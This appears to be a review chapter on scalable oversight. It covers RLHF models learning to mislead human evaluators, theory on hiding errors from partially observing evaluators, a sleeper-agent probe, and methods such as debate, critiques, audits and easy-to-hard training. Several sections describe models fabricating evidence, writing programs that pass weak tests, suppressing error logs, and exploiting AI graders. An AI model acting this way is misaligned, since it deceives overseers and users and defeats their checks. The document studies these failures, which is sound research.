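The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions it got wrong could not affect the comparison. This is also why the same starting model can have two different rates in the reading rows.

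In the task-specific setting, evaluators choosing between two options did worse than a coin toss after the model's training. The scoring contributed to this because it counted "I'm not sure" as rejecting the model's answer, which was an error if the answer was correct. But unsure responses cannot explain the higher false positive rates, since they never counted as approval. On the reading task, evaluators also became more likely to accept a wrong answer with complete confidence.

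The researchers checked whether a few gullible people could account for the result, and found that the error rate rose for 71% of evaluators in the task-specific reading setting, 76% in the general one and 90% in programming. They also checked for reduced effort. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

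Chance is also unlikely to explain the increases of 18 to 24 percentage points in the false positive rate. Each rate seems to be based on about 100 questions. With one judgment per question, the difference between two such rates would have a standard error of about 7 points.

A control experiment tested whether reinforcement learning itself made wrong answers more convincing. The researchers trained models on true correctness and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than before. In the reading task, the reward did not depend on the quality of the argument, so the arguments stayed unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. The flawed training rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, had therefore made wrong answers more convincing.

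### How wrong answers became convincing

The reading model made up evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the earlier fabrications irrelevant or nonsensical and the later ones more persuasive. In one case, an evaluator rejected the starting model's evidence for a wrong answer but wrote that the trained model's evidence "directly states that Park's disguise was so good". The trained model also supported wrong answers with real quotations taken out of context. An evaluator could verify these quotations without noticing that the context was missing.

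RLHF also made the model's arguments more consistent. Before RLHF, they sometimes started by supporting one option and ended up supporting the other, which revealed the mistake. The trained model's arguments supported the same option throughout, and their errors in causal reasoning were harder to notice.

In programming, wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, while those from the starting model typically failed the first. The reward makes this likely even if the model learns nothing about evaluators. Suppose 30 of 100 programs are correct, 30 pass simple tests but fail harder ones, and 40 fail even the simple tests. An evaluator who runs only simple tests approves 60 programs, including 30 of the 70 wrong ones, for a false positive rate of 43%. Now suppose training gets another 20 programs through the simple tests without making them correct.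 The evaluator approves 80 programs, and the false positive rate rises to 71%, although the number of correct programs is still 30.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. For one problem, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%. Evaluators could easily find the mistake in the first program because it was in a separate function. The second program had tangled loops and conditions, so evaluators relied on their own tests, all of which it passed.

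Wen and colleagues then tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF model. One possible explanation is that the RLHF model did not represent its wrong programs as wrong, in which case the programs would mislead evaluators without the model being dishonest.

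### What the models received during training

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which the machine learning conference ICLR later included in its 2026 blog-post track. They accept that training on human approval can teach a model to mislead people, and note that training on user feedback has already done so. But they doubt that the original experiment shows how much this happens in standard RLHF with hired labelers.

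They had planned to extend the experiment using feedback from AI models. When they reran the general reading setting with the original code, they got a similar result, with the training reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, some preferring A and others B. The starting model that Wen and colleagues released had the same problem, answering B 88.5% of the time.

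A possible reason is that the code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage, before giving it to the language model. Llama 2 can process up to 4,096 tokens, so some shortening was necessary, but much less than this. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. It judged the shortened story insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. GPT-4o was a reasonable judge of this, since it chose the correct option at least 92% of the time when given the full story.

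The reward model had even less information, since it received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but no part of the story. In the task-specific setting, it was also trained on human judgments without being given the stories. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding like arguments people had accepted, but could not check whether a quotation was real.

Readers of the original paper could not easily have discovered this. A table in its appendix omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, even though the language model received the opening of the story. The paper does not mention that the stories were shortened.

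These omissions left the model little room to become more accurate. If the shortened story is enough to answer 12% of the questions and the model guesses on the other 88%, its expected accuracy is 12% plus half of 88%, or 56%. The starting model was already at about 52%. The highest achievable accuracy could be above 56%, because the opening of a story may make one answer more likely without settling the question, and the control model trained on correctness did improve. Still, the lack of improvement in the main reading experiments is weak evidence about what RLHF does when a model can find the answer.

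The missing stories also help explain the invented evidence. A model that has to argue for an option without the relevant part of the story must write something vague or make something up. Training then favours the inventions that sound best, because the reward model cannot detect that they are made up.

### Results with the full stories

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general reading experiment but gave both the language model and the reward model the full story. They switched to Llama 3.1 8B because they needed a model that could process longer texts. They also had it reason before choosing an answer, whereas the original model had chosen first and then justified its choice. In a new prompt, they asked the reward model to judge whether the answer was correct and described a checker that marks which quotations match the story exactly.

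Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with all these changes. The researchers also ran a version with the new model and prompts but the old story restrictions, to find out how much the stories contributed.

| Version | Model and prompts | Story for the language model | Story for the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Llama 2, answer first | Opening only | None | About 52%, then 50% |
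| New model and prompts only | Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Opening only | None | Stayed close to chance |
| All changes | Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Full | Full | 49%, then 72% |

The last two versions differ only in access to the story, so access accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy. It does not explain why accuracy stopped falling, because that had already happened in the middle version, without the story. The newer model or the new prompts must be responsible, but the researchers did not test these separately. They still attribute the reward hacking in the original experiment entirely to the missing information, which the result of the middle version contradicts.

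Part of this disagreement comes from how reward hacking is defined. Chandna and colleagues count a run as reward hacking only if the training reward rises while accuracy falls. In the middle version, the reward rose and accuracy stayed near chance, which still counts as reward hacking in the usual, broader sense. The original fall in accuracy was only about two points, so its disappearance matters less than the 23-point gain from 49% to 72%.

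Truthfulness may not account for all of that gain. Llama 3.1 scored 49% on two-option questions despite having access to the full story, which is odd because guessing would give 50%. The researchers think their SFT stage was too limited. Early in reinforcement learning, some responses also hit the length limit before reaching an answer, so the model may have improved partly by learning to finish its answers in the required format.

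Each run took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors, and the researchers had a small academic budget. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. They argue that a model must exploit the reward model before it can mislead people in this way, so a run without reward hacking should not produce misleading answers.

This argument is incomplete because the false positive rate concerns only wrong answers. A model with 72% accuracy is still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has measured whether those wrong answers became more convincing even as their number fell.

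In the original experiment, about 48% of the starting model's answers were wrong and evaluators accepted 46.7% of those, so about 22% of all its answers were both wrong and approved. After training, this share was about 35%. Even if evaluators accepted wrong answers from the 72% accurate model at the same high rate of 70.2%, the share would be about 20% by a rough calculation. Compared with the original starting model, evaluators would be worse at spotting a mistake, but slightly fewer mistakes would get past them.

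### The reply from the original researchers

Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the story from the reward model to simulate realistic conditions, in which people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long article. Earlier studies of debate between models, they said, had also used judges who could not read the full text. They added that widely used training software often shortens inputs and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long documents.

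They also defended the word "unintended", saying that they had not instructed or fine-tuned the model to deceive anyone and had not explicitly rewarded deception. They described the experiment as a "model organism", a model that researchers create with a particular problem in order to study it, and said that flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They wrote that intentionality is a spectrum and that people can disagree about where to draw the line.

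The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the language model. Even with the passage in front of them, evaluators given three minutes correctly judged only 57% to 59% of the starting model's answers to reading questions, not much better than guessing. Labels from such evaluators would contain little information about truth, so it is not absurd to simulate them with a reward model that has little access to the truth.

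But unlike the reward model, a hurried reader can search the passage for a suspicious quotation. The task-specific reward model was also trained on judgments from the earlier study, which set no time limit. Chandna and colleagues point out that judges in that study had other help, including a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine.

Simulating hurried evaluators also does not justify withholding most of the story from the model being trained. In practice, the model often has far more information than the person judging it. A company that could not afford to train on long documents could use shorter ones instead of asking the model questions it could not answer.

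The reply also changes what the experiment can establish. The paper described its pipeline as standard, in contrast to earlier work that used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked". If the flaws were part of the design, the experiment shows what can happen under those flaws, but not how often they occur when companies train models.

### How much of the result survives

In the human evaluation, people accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers, and the reanalysis gives no reason to doubt those measurements. The dispute is over whether similar increases would occur in a competently run pipeline. For reading, the reported increases of about 24 points are probably higher than such a pipeline would produce, because the training made it nearly impossible for the models to succeed honestly and hard to penalise them for making things up.

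The programming result is better supported because its reward came from running the program, so the missing stories did not affect it. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. They did not rerun this setting, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect. The result's weakness is that the original researchers chose the two-test reward themselves. The reward resembles what evaluators do, but it did not come from a reward model trained on their judgments.

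Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* that studies of deception and similar behaviour often report one experimental configuration without testing whether the result depends on it. In one test, they scored the same model outputs with different automated judges and cutoffs, and the measured rate of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Fluri helped supervise the paper, so it is not an independent assessment of this dispute, but the reading experiment is a clear example of the problem it describes, because an unreported choice affected the result.

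The two sets of results are compatible on the main point. The reward model's score could rise without the answers becoming more accurate when it had no access to the story, but the same kind of training produced many more correct answers when it did. The reward model with access had learned from ordinary Chatbot Arena preferences, not from labels of correct answers to these questions. Preference data can therefore be enough to improve truthfulness, as long as the person or model applying the preferences has the information needed to recognise the truth.

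### A theory of evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this condition mathematically. They were concerned with AI systems that browse the web or run software, doing much of their work out of the user's sight. Earlier theory had assumed that evaluators observe everything. Under that assumption, enough comparisons reveal what the evaluators want, and a model that maximises the learned reward does what they want.

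Their simplest example is an AI assistant that installs software by typing commands. The evaluator sees only a log of the output. If the assistant fails to install CUDA, a package for programming graphics processors, the log normally shows an error. But the assistant can discard error messages by adding a short instruction to its command. The log then contains nothing about CUDA, just as it would if the assistant had never tried to install it.

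The evaluator has to guess whether an empty log means that the installation was skipped or that it failed and the error was hidden. Suppose skipping the installation is worth 0 points, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because it also leaves the user uninformed. An evaluator who thinks an empty log hides a failure with probability $p$ would value it at $-6p$.

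| Evaluator's belief that an empty log hides a failure | Apparent value of an empty log | Value of a visible error | Behaviour that training favours after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 | −5 | Hiding the error |
| 50% | −3.0 | −5 | Hiding the error |
| 90% | −5.4 | −5 | Showing the error |

*The point values are invented for illustration.*

With these values, training favours hiding errors unless the evaluator's suspicion is above about 83%. Below that level, the evaluator rewards the worse behaviour despite wanting the right outcome and comparing the two logs sensibly given their beliefs. When Lang and colleagues ran a version of this example on a computer, the behaviour switched exactly where their theory predicted.

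In general, let $s$ be everything that happened, $O(s)$ the part the evaluator observes, and $G(s)$ the true value of the outcome. The evaluator's belief, $B(s' \mid O(s))$, is the probability they assign to each possible course of events $s'$ given what they observed. With enough comparisons, standard RLHF learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

which is how good the outcome looks to the evaluator. Two courses of events that produce the same observation must get the same score, even if one is much worse than the other.

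The evaluator can overestimate an outcome or underestimate it. Write $\bar{E}^+$ for the average overestimate, $\bar{E}^-$ for the average underestimate, $J$ for a model's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its apparent average value. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

A model that is best according to the evaluator but not truly best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than a model that is truly best but not best according to the evaluator. The difference $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is therefore larger for the first model, so it must have a higher $\bar{E}^+$, a lower $\bar{E}^-$, or both.

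Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation "deceptive inflation", which happens, for example, when the assistant hides an error. They call the other case "overjustification", where the model gives up real value to avoid being underrated. In their example of overjustification, an assistant installs NumPy, a Python package that produces no message when installation succeeds. An evaluator who suspects that the assistant skipped the installation will score a log with no success message too low. The assistant therefore learns to produce a long, detailed log, even though the evaluator would rather not read one.

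Making evaluators more suspicious is therefore only a partial remedy, because while trusting evaluators encourage the model to hide failures, distrustful ones encourage it to waste effort proving its successes. Without seeing more, an evaluator would judge the model correctly on average only if they knew exactly how it behaved and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge.

The theory matches the programming experiment fairly well. An evaluator who runs three tests sees a program's behaviour on only three inputs, and can't tell a program that works from one that passes those tests but fails on other inputs. The reading experiment matches less well, because the theory assumes that the model can observe everything and only the evaluator's view is limited. For most of the training questions, the reading model did not have the answer either, so its behaviour was closer to bluffing than to hiding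 an error it had seen.

The definitions require only that training raises the apparent value by making the evaluator's estimate too high. They do not require any intention to deceive, so they are useful in a dispute where the two sides disagree about intent. But the theorem concerns models that fully maximise the learned reward, and it does not predict how large the effect will be in ordinary training. It therefore cannot be used to defend the effect sizes in the reading experiment.

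### Correcting for what evaluators cannot see

If developers knew what evaluators believe when they see a given log, they could account for those beliefs when learning from the comparisons. Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of their two examples, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew. Standard RLHF led to the wrong behaviour in all four versions. The corrected method led to the right behaviour in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

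Even perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs may not be enough to recover the evaluator's true values. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The comparisons can show only the average value the evaluator places on those two cases, so a reward function that greatly overvalues suppressing errors can fit all the data. More comparisons of the same kind would not rule it out. But in the NumPy example, the comparisons are enough to recover the true values.

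When the comparisons are sufficient in this way, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the learned values. But those beliefs would be difficult to measure outside a toy example, because they vary from person to person and nobody forms a belief about every file and process on a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features they care about, such as whether the software works.

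The problem grows as AI agents take on longer tasks. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) builds on this theory and notes that people may lack the time and capacity to review everything an agent did.

Developers can also let evaluators see more. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few hard-to-obtain judgments based on full information with many easier ones based on partial information. An evaluator could also question the model about what the evaluator couldn't see, but this works only if there is a way to get the model to report what it knows.

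## Debate, critiques and audits: helping evaluators check answers

Showing evaluators more of what the model saw helps only if they can use it. A reader with three minutes cannot absorb a long story, and a labeler who never studied physics gains little from a full derivation. Researchers have therefore tried having another model help evaluators by arguing against an answer, pointing out its flaws or challenging a label that a person has already given it.

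### Two models argue before a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. Two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. The proposal assumes that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one when an opponent is looking for its weak points.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on QuALITY, the set of reading questions that Wen and colleagues also used. Each question again had one correct option and one tempting wrong option. Two copies of a model received the story, and each was assigned an answer to defend. In each of three rounds, both copies wrote up to 150 words at the same time, after seeing the arguments from earlier rounds. A program checked every quotation against the story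 and marked exact matches as verified. The judge could not see the story and was told to trust only verified quotations. After reading the debate, the judge chose an answer.

For comparison, some judges saw only the question and the two options. Others took part in a "consultancy", where a single model argued for one answer, and that answer was wrong half the time.

| What the judge had | Human judges | Language model as judge |
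|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The story itself | 89% | 92.5% |

*Share of correct verdicts. The 89% comes from an earlier study, and Khan and colleagues expected people to do at least that well on their questions.*

With debate, human judges were nearly as accurate as people who had read the story. For the model judge, debate closed about three-fifths of the accuracy gap between having no help and having the story.

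Khan and colleagues then made the arguments more persuasive. The arguing model wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model, which could not see the story, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. This selection is partly like training on human approval, because both favor what convinces the evaluator. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did, because the selection helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones.

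The researchers measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which are best known from chess and amount to the Bradley–Terry model in different units. Let $E^C$ be a model's rating when it defends correct answers and $E^I$ its rating when it defends wrong ones. If the model debates a copy of itself, the judge should choose the correct answer with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(E^C-E^I)/400}}$$

A 100-point lead for the correct side corresponds to 64% judge accuracy, a 200-point lead to 76% and a 350-point lead to 88%. If greater persuasiveness helped both sides equally, the lead would stay the same and judges would be no more accurate. In the experiment, the correct side's lead was larger with more persuasive models, so judges were more accurate.

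In debates where human judges could not question the debaters, the judges reported at least 75% confidence in their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. A developer could keep only the confident verdicts as training labels, but would then have no labels for the questions judges found hardest. Letting judges question the debaters after each round did not make the verdicts more accurate.

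When human judges chose the wrong answer, it was usually because the debater defending the right answer had argued badly, often by picking poor quotations. Adding more judges to the same debate would not reliably correct such mistakes, because they would all read the same weak argument.

### Where debate helps less

The judges in this experiment lacked only the story, and the debaters could show them verified quotations from it. A judge who lacks the skill to follow an argument has a different problem. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was right. They also note that a model may know things it cannot easily cite.

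Earlier experiments had been less successful. Two studies by Alicia Parrish and others in 2022 found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023 Julian Michael and others introduced the setup in which only the debaters can see the story, but found no benefit when the debaters were language models. Khan and colleagues used stronger debaters and selected their best arguments.

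Later work at Google DeepMind found that the benefit of debate depends on the task. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Zachary Kenton and others, 2024) used models as judges on tasks that included reading, mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. But debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, and results on the other tasks were mixed. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though by less than in earlier studies.

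Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments without changing the model that wrote them. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael (2024) instead trained a model to win debates against itself. Model judges answered reading questions more accurately after this training. Training a consultant to persuade the judges did not improve their accuracy. This supports the idea that the opponent helps the judge, not just the extra argument, but the task again let debaters quote a text.

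In all these debates, the possible answers also included the correct one. If both debaters defend false answers, a judge who must choose between them will still produce a label, just as a labeler does when comparing two wrong birthdays.

### Critiques that find bugs and invent them

A critique is simpler than a debate. One model writes an answer, another lists what is wrong with it, and the evaluator reads both before judging. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to critique code.

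Contractors created training examples by inserting subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describing each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then compared several critiques of the same code, and because they knew where the inserted bug was, they could tell whether each critique had caught it. OpenAI used these comparisons to train the critic with ordinary RLHF, except that the labelers already knew part of the correct answer.

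On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. That figure measures approval, which a confident critique of a harmless line might also win. The models also caught more bugs than contractors whom OpenAI paid to review code, which is more direct evidence that they find real errors. The critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", even though most of those tasks did not involve code. Some of the labels OpenAI had been training on were therefore wrong in ways a model could detect.

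The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead an evaluator to reject a correct answer. Suppose 20 of 100 programs contain a bug, and a critic catches 16 of them but also reports a false bug in 16 of the other 80. Half of the programs it flags are correct. An evaluator who trusted every critique would mislabel 20 programs (the 4 missed and the 16 wrongly flagged), as many as one who approved everything. When McAleese and colleagues had contractors work with the critic, the teams caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones, so the contractors helped mostly by discarding false alarms.

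*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used repetition to filter out false alarms. A model with access to medical guidelines made five checks of each of the 1,047 labels in the test portion of MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations based on patient notes. The researchers treated a label as a likely error only if at least four of the five runs found a clinically significant mistake. If each run independently had a 20% chance of reporting a nonexistent mistake, a correct label would be flagged less than 1% of the time. But runs of the same model are not independent. If the model misunderstands a guideline, it may report the same nonexistent mistake all five times, so a physician is still needed to catch such errors.

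### Specialists who miss errors in their own fields

Debates and critiques are mainly meant to help evaluators who know less than the model. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, found that specialists also need help. They recruited specialists with PhD-level expertise in fields such as control theory, public health and environmental engineering. Each specialist proposed six research questions in an area where they had published, and deep research systems wrote a report on each. The specialists picked the three reports they felt most confident about and checked about 40 claims in each.

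A quarter of the claims were hidden tests. For most of these, the researchers took a real sentence from a report and inserted an error, such as a made-up reference or a reversed cause and effect. The others were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed against the cited source. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew they had to pass them to receive full pay. Without assistance, they judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

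The 60.8% mainly reflects how often the specialists missed an error, because 120 of the 143 test claims contained inserted errors. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored about 84%. If the specialists correctly accepted 95% of the sound claims, they caught only about 54% of the errors. In the rest of the test set, about 27% of claims were unsupported according to the final labels. A specialist with the same error rates would judge about 84% of those claims correctly but would still approve almost half of the unsupported ones.

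### Revising labels through dispute

Huang and colleagues proposed a procedure called audit-then-score to correct such labels. An AI agent checks each claim, and where it disagrees with the current label, it submits its own verdict with supporting evidence. An auditor compares this evidence with the reasons behind the current label and accepts whichever case is stronger. The researchers update the labels before scoring the agent against them.

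In the first audit, the specialists reviewed the verdicts of an agent based on GPT-4.1. The paper's percentages correspond to these numbers of test claims:

| Specialist before the audit | Agent | Claims | Specialist correct after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists accepted most of the agent's valid corrections, and it misled them on only 4 claims. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, compared with roughly 73% for the agent alone. But the audit did not fix any of the 16 claims that both the specialists and the agent had got wrong.

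Two more audits with stronger agents, the last based on GPT-5, raised accuracy to 85.3% and then 90.9%. Each took less time than the one before because there were fewer disputes to settle. Together, the three audits took about a third of the specialists' total time, and the initial unassisted check took the rest.

Auditors may not always need to be people. When one agent audited another, the resulting verdicts were more accurate than the audited agent's own, even when the auditor was the weaker of the two. Huang and colleagues concluded that the available evidence limited the auditors more than their ability to weigh it. An auditor can combine what two agents found, but a person or an agent still has to find the decisive paper.

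Huang and colleagues' own fact-checking agent, DeepFact-Eval, scored 83.4% on the finished benchmark, against 69.1% for the best alternative. But versions of DeepFact-Eval had proposed revisions to the benchmark's labels in two of the three audits, so the benchmark may favour its way of reasoning. The researchers recognise this risk and plan to have experts recheck the labels once updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

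They also tested DeepFact-Eval on older benchmarks and examined its disagreements with the existing labels. After they corrected for doubtful labels, its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and from 82.0% to 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench. An audit limited to disagreements can only raise the system's score, because nobody rechecks the claims where the system's answer and the label match but are both wrong.

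Auditors can also reduce the influence of an existing answer by working on the problem first. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists who audited two benchmarks had to outline their own approach to each problem before reading the reference solution. They then checked the solution and corrected it if necessary. The project team reviewed the submissions, but only one physicist reviewed each problem, so an error the physicist introduced could still end up in the new answer key.

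Audits of this kind work best when decisive evidence already exists. DeepFact-Eval searches published literature and cannot run experiments, so it is of little use for questions the literature has not settled.

### Can a model replace the human judge?

Debates, critiques and audits still take people's time, and developers would save much of it if a model could make the final judgment. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, model judges were less accurate than people in every format. They also tended to favour an argument because of its position or length, so the researchers had to run each debate in both orders and impose strict word limits. Those judge models are now old, but more recent ones have similar problems on questions without an answer key.

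*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Choosing a good research direction is hard to reward automatically, because nobody knows a project's value until it has been carried out, and often not until years later.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals for the benchmark only if one researcher was strongly confident in both scores after discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which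 left 92 pairs.

The "correct" answer to each pair is therefore one researcher's preference. To estimate how often another researcher would agree, Baig and colleagues compared these preferences with scores from the two people who had judged the same question but had not taken part in that researcher's discussion. Excluding ties, the scores matched the preferences 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. None of the other models did clearly better than chance. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's best result is only slightly better than what luck could produce. The test is large enough to show a gap between the models and the researchers, but too small to rank most of the models.

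Some of the models' errors did not depend on the researchers' taste. Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs of proposals written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so this evidence is tentative.

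### Labels that are themselves judgments

The researchers often disagreed with one another before Baig and colleagues filtered their judgments. On proposals written for the same question, researchers in separate discussion pairs agreed 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards, about the rate expected by chance. Discussion increased agreement only when a researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and these cases made up less than a fifth of the comparisons after discussion. The 77% figure describes the pairs of proposals on which people were most likely to agree, so it overstates how reliably they judge research proposals in general.

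The recorded discussions help explain the disagreements. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. More time or a good critique could correct such mistakes. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which an experiment might settle. But 21% arose because the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality, and more evidence about the proposals might not resolve those.

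Even when one proposal really is better, errors in the labels make a benchmark score hard to interpret. Suppose the labels and the comparison researchers are equally accurate and make independent errors. If they agree 77% of the time, each picks the better proposal about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then score only about 87%, because the remaining labels are wrong. But if the researchers share a bias, because they belong to the same small field or follow the same fashions, they could agree 77% of the time while being much less accurate. The benchmark scores cannot show which is the case, because no one has carried out the proposals to see which were worthwhile.

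A commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, an online forum, objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The commenter estimated that researchers spent about 10 minutes on each proposal, including discussion. This matches the study's schedule, which allowed 90 minutes of individual work and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals. The models could not search the web and had no discussion stage. Better conditions might raise both scores, so 60% and 77% do not show the best that the people or the models could do.

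Other benchmarks get their labels from different sources. *TastyBench* ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations, which requires no expert judges but rewards popularity as well as quality. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SoundnessBench, which tests whether models can tell if the methods in 1,099 real research proposals are sound. Its labels come from peer reviewers' assessments, with separate expert judgments for 327 of them. Whether a method is sound is a narrower question than whether a project is worth doing and should be easier for experts to settle, but these labels are still opinions.

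Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took first place on TasteVal, a test of research judgment, but warns that TasteVal may mostly measure experimental design and that the result may reflect leaked test material. He also observes that Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. A model trained with an AI judge can learn to exploit that judge's weaknesses, just as it can exploit a person's.

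Models do much better at alignment research when they can measure what works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. Their best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Public benchmarks scored the results, so nobody had to judge in advance which ideas were promising. The agents could try a method, measure its effect and try again, which a judge comparing two untested proposals cannot do.

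## Training without truth labels on the hard questions

For some questions, no benchmark can score the answers, and debates, critiques and audits cannot always settle which answer is true. A developer who wants true answers to those questions has to train a model without labeling the answers as true or false.

One option is easy-to-hard generalization, which means training on questions whose answers people can check and hoping that the behaviour carries over to questions whose answers they cannot. Another is unsupervised elicitation, which uses no truth labels. Some unsupervised methods search for answers that are consistent with one another. Peer prediction instead rewards a model for answers that help predict other models' answers.

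### From easy questions to hard ones

People label school science questions more reliably than university ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, cite evidence that people with or working towards a PhD can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems wrong. They asked how much a model loses if it trains only on the easier questions, and measured this with the "supervision gap recovered":

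$$\text{SGR}=\frac{\text{Easy}-\text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard}-\text{Unsupervised}}$$

The three terms are the model's accuracies on hard questions after training on easy questions, after training on hard questions, and with no training. If it scores 50% with no training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, easy training has recovered 80% of the gap.

On science, mathematics and general knowledge questions, open models such as Llama 2 70B usually recovered 70 to 100%. Some tests used only ten solved examples in the prompt instead of training. Hase and colleagues therefore think that easy examples lead a model to use knowledge it already has rather than teach it new skills. Easy questions could even work better than hard ones when the hard ones had twice as many labeling errors. But the benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty between the examples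 and the test questions grew. On university science questions, the share recovered was 74% with eighth-grade science examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found much weaker results in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They used the past scores of thousands of language models to estimate the difficulty of each question in six benchmarks, then sorted each benchmark's questions into ten levels. They fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. The gain shrank as the distance grew, and accuracy sometimes fell below the model's score before fine-tuning.

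Kordi and colleagues present this as a challenge to the earlier result, but the two studies measured different things. Kordi and colleagues ranked questions by how hard they are for models, which had little relation to how hard they are for people. A developer without truth labels needs to know about questions that are hard for people, since those are the ones nobody can label. Kordi and colleagues also used models that had already been instruction-tuned, which may have left less for easy examples to bring out. Both studies nevertheless found that training on easy questions helps less as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions widens, and that gap is widest for questions that no person can answer.

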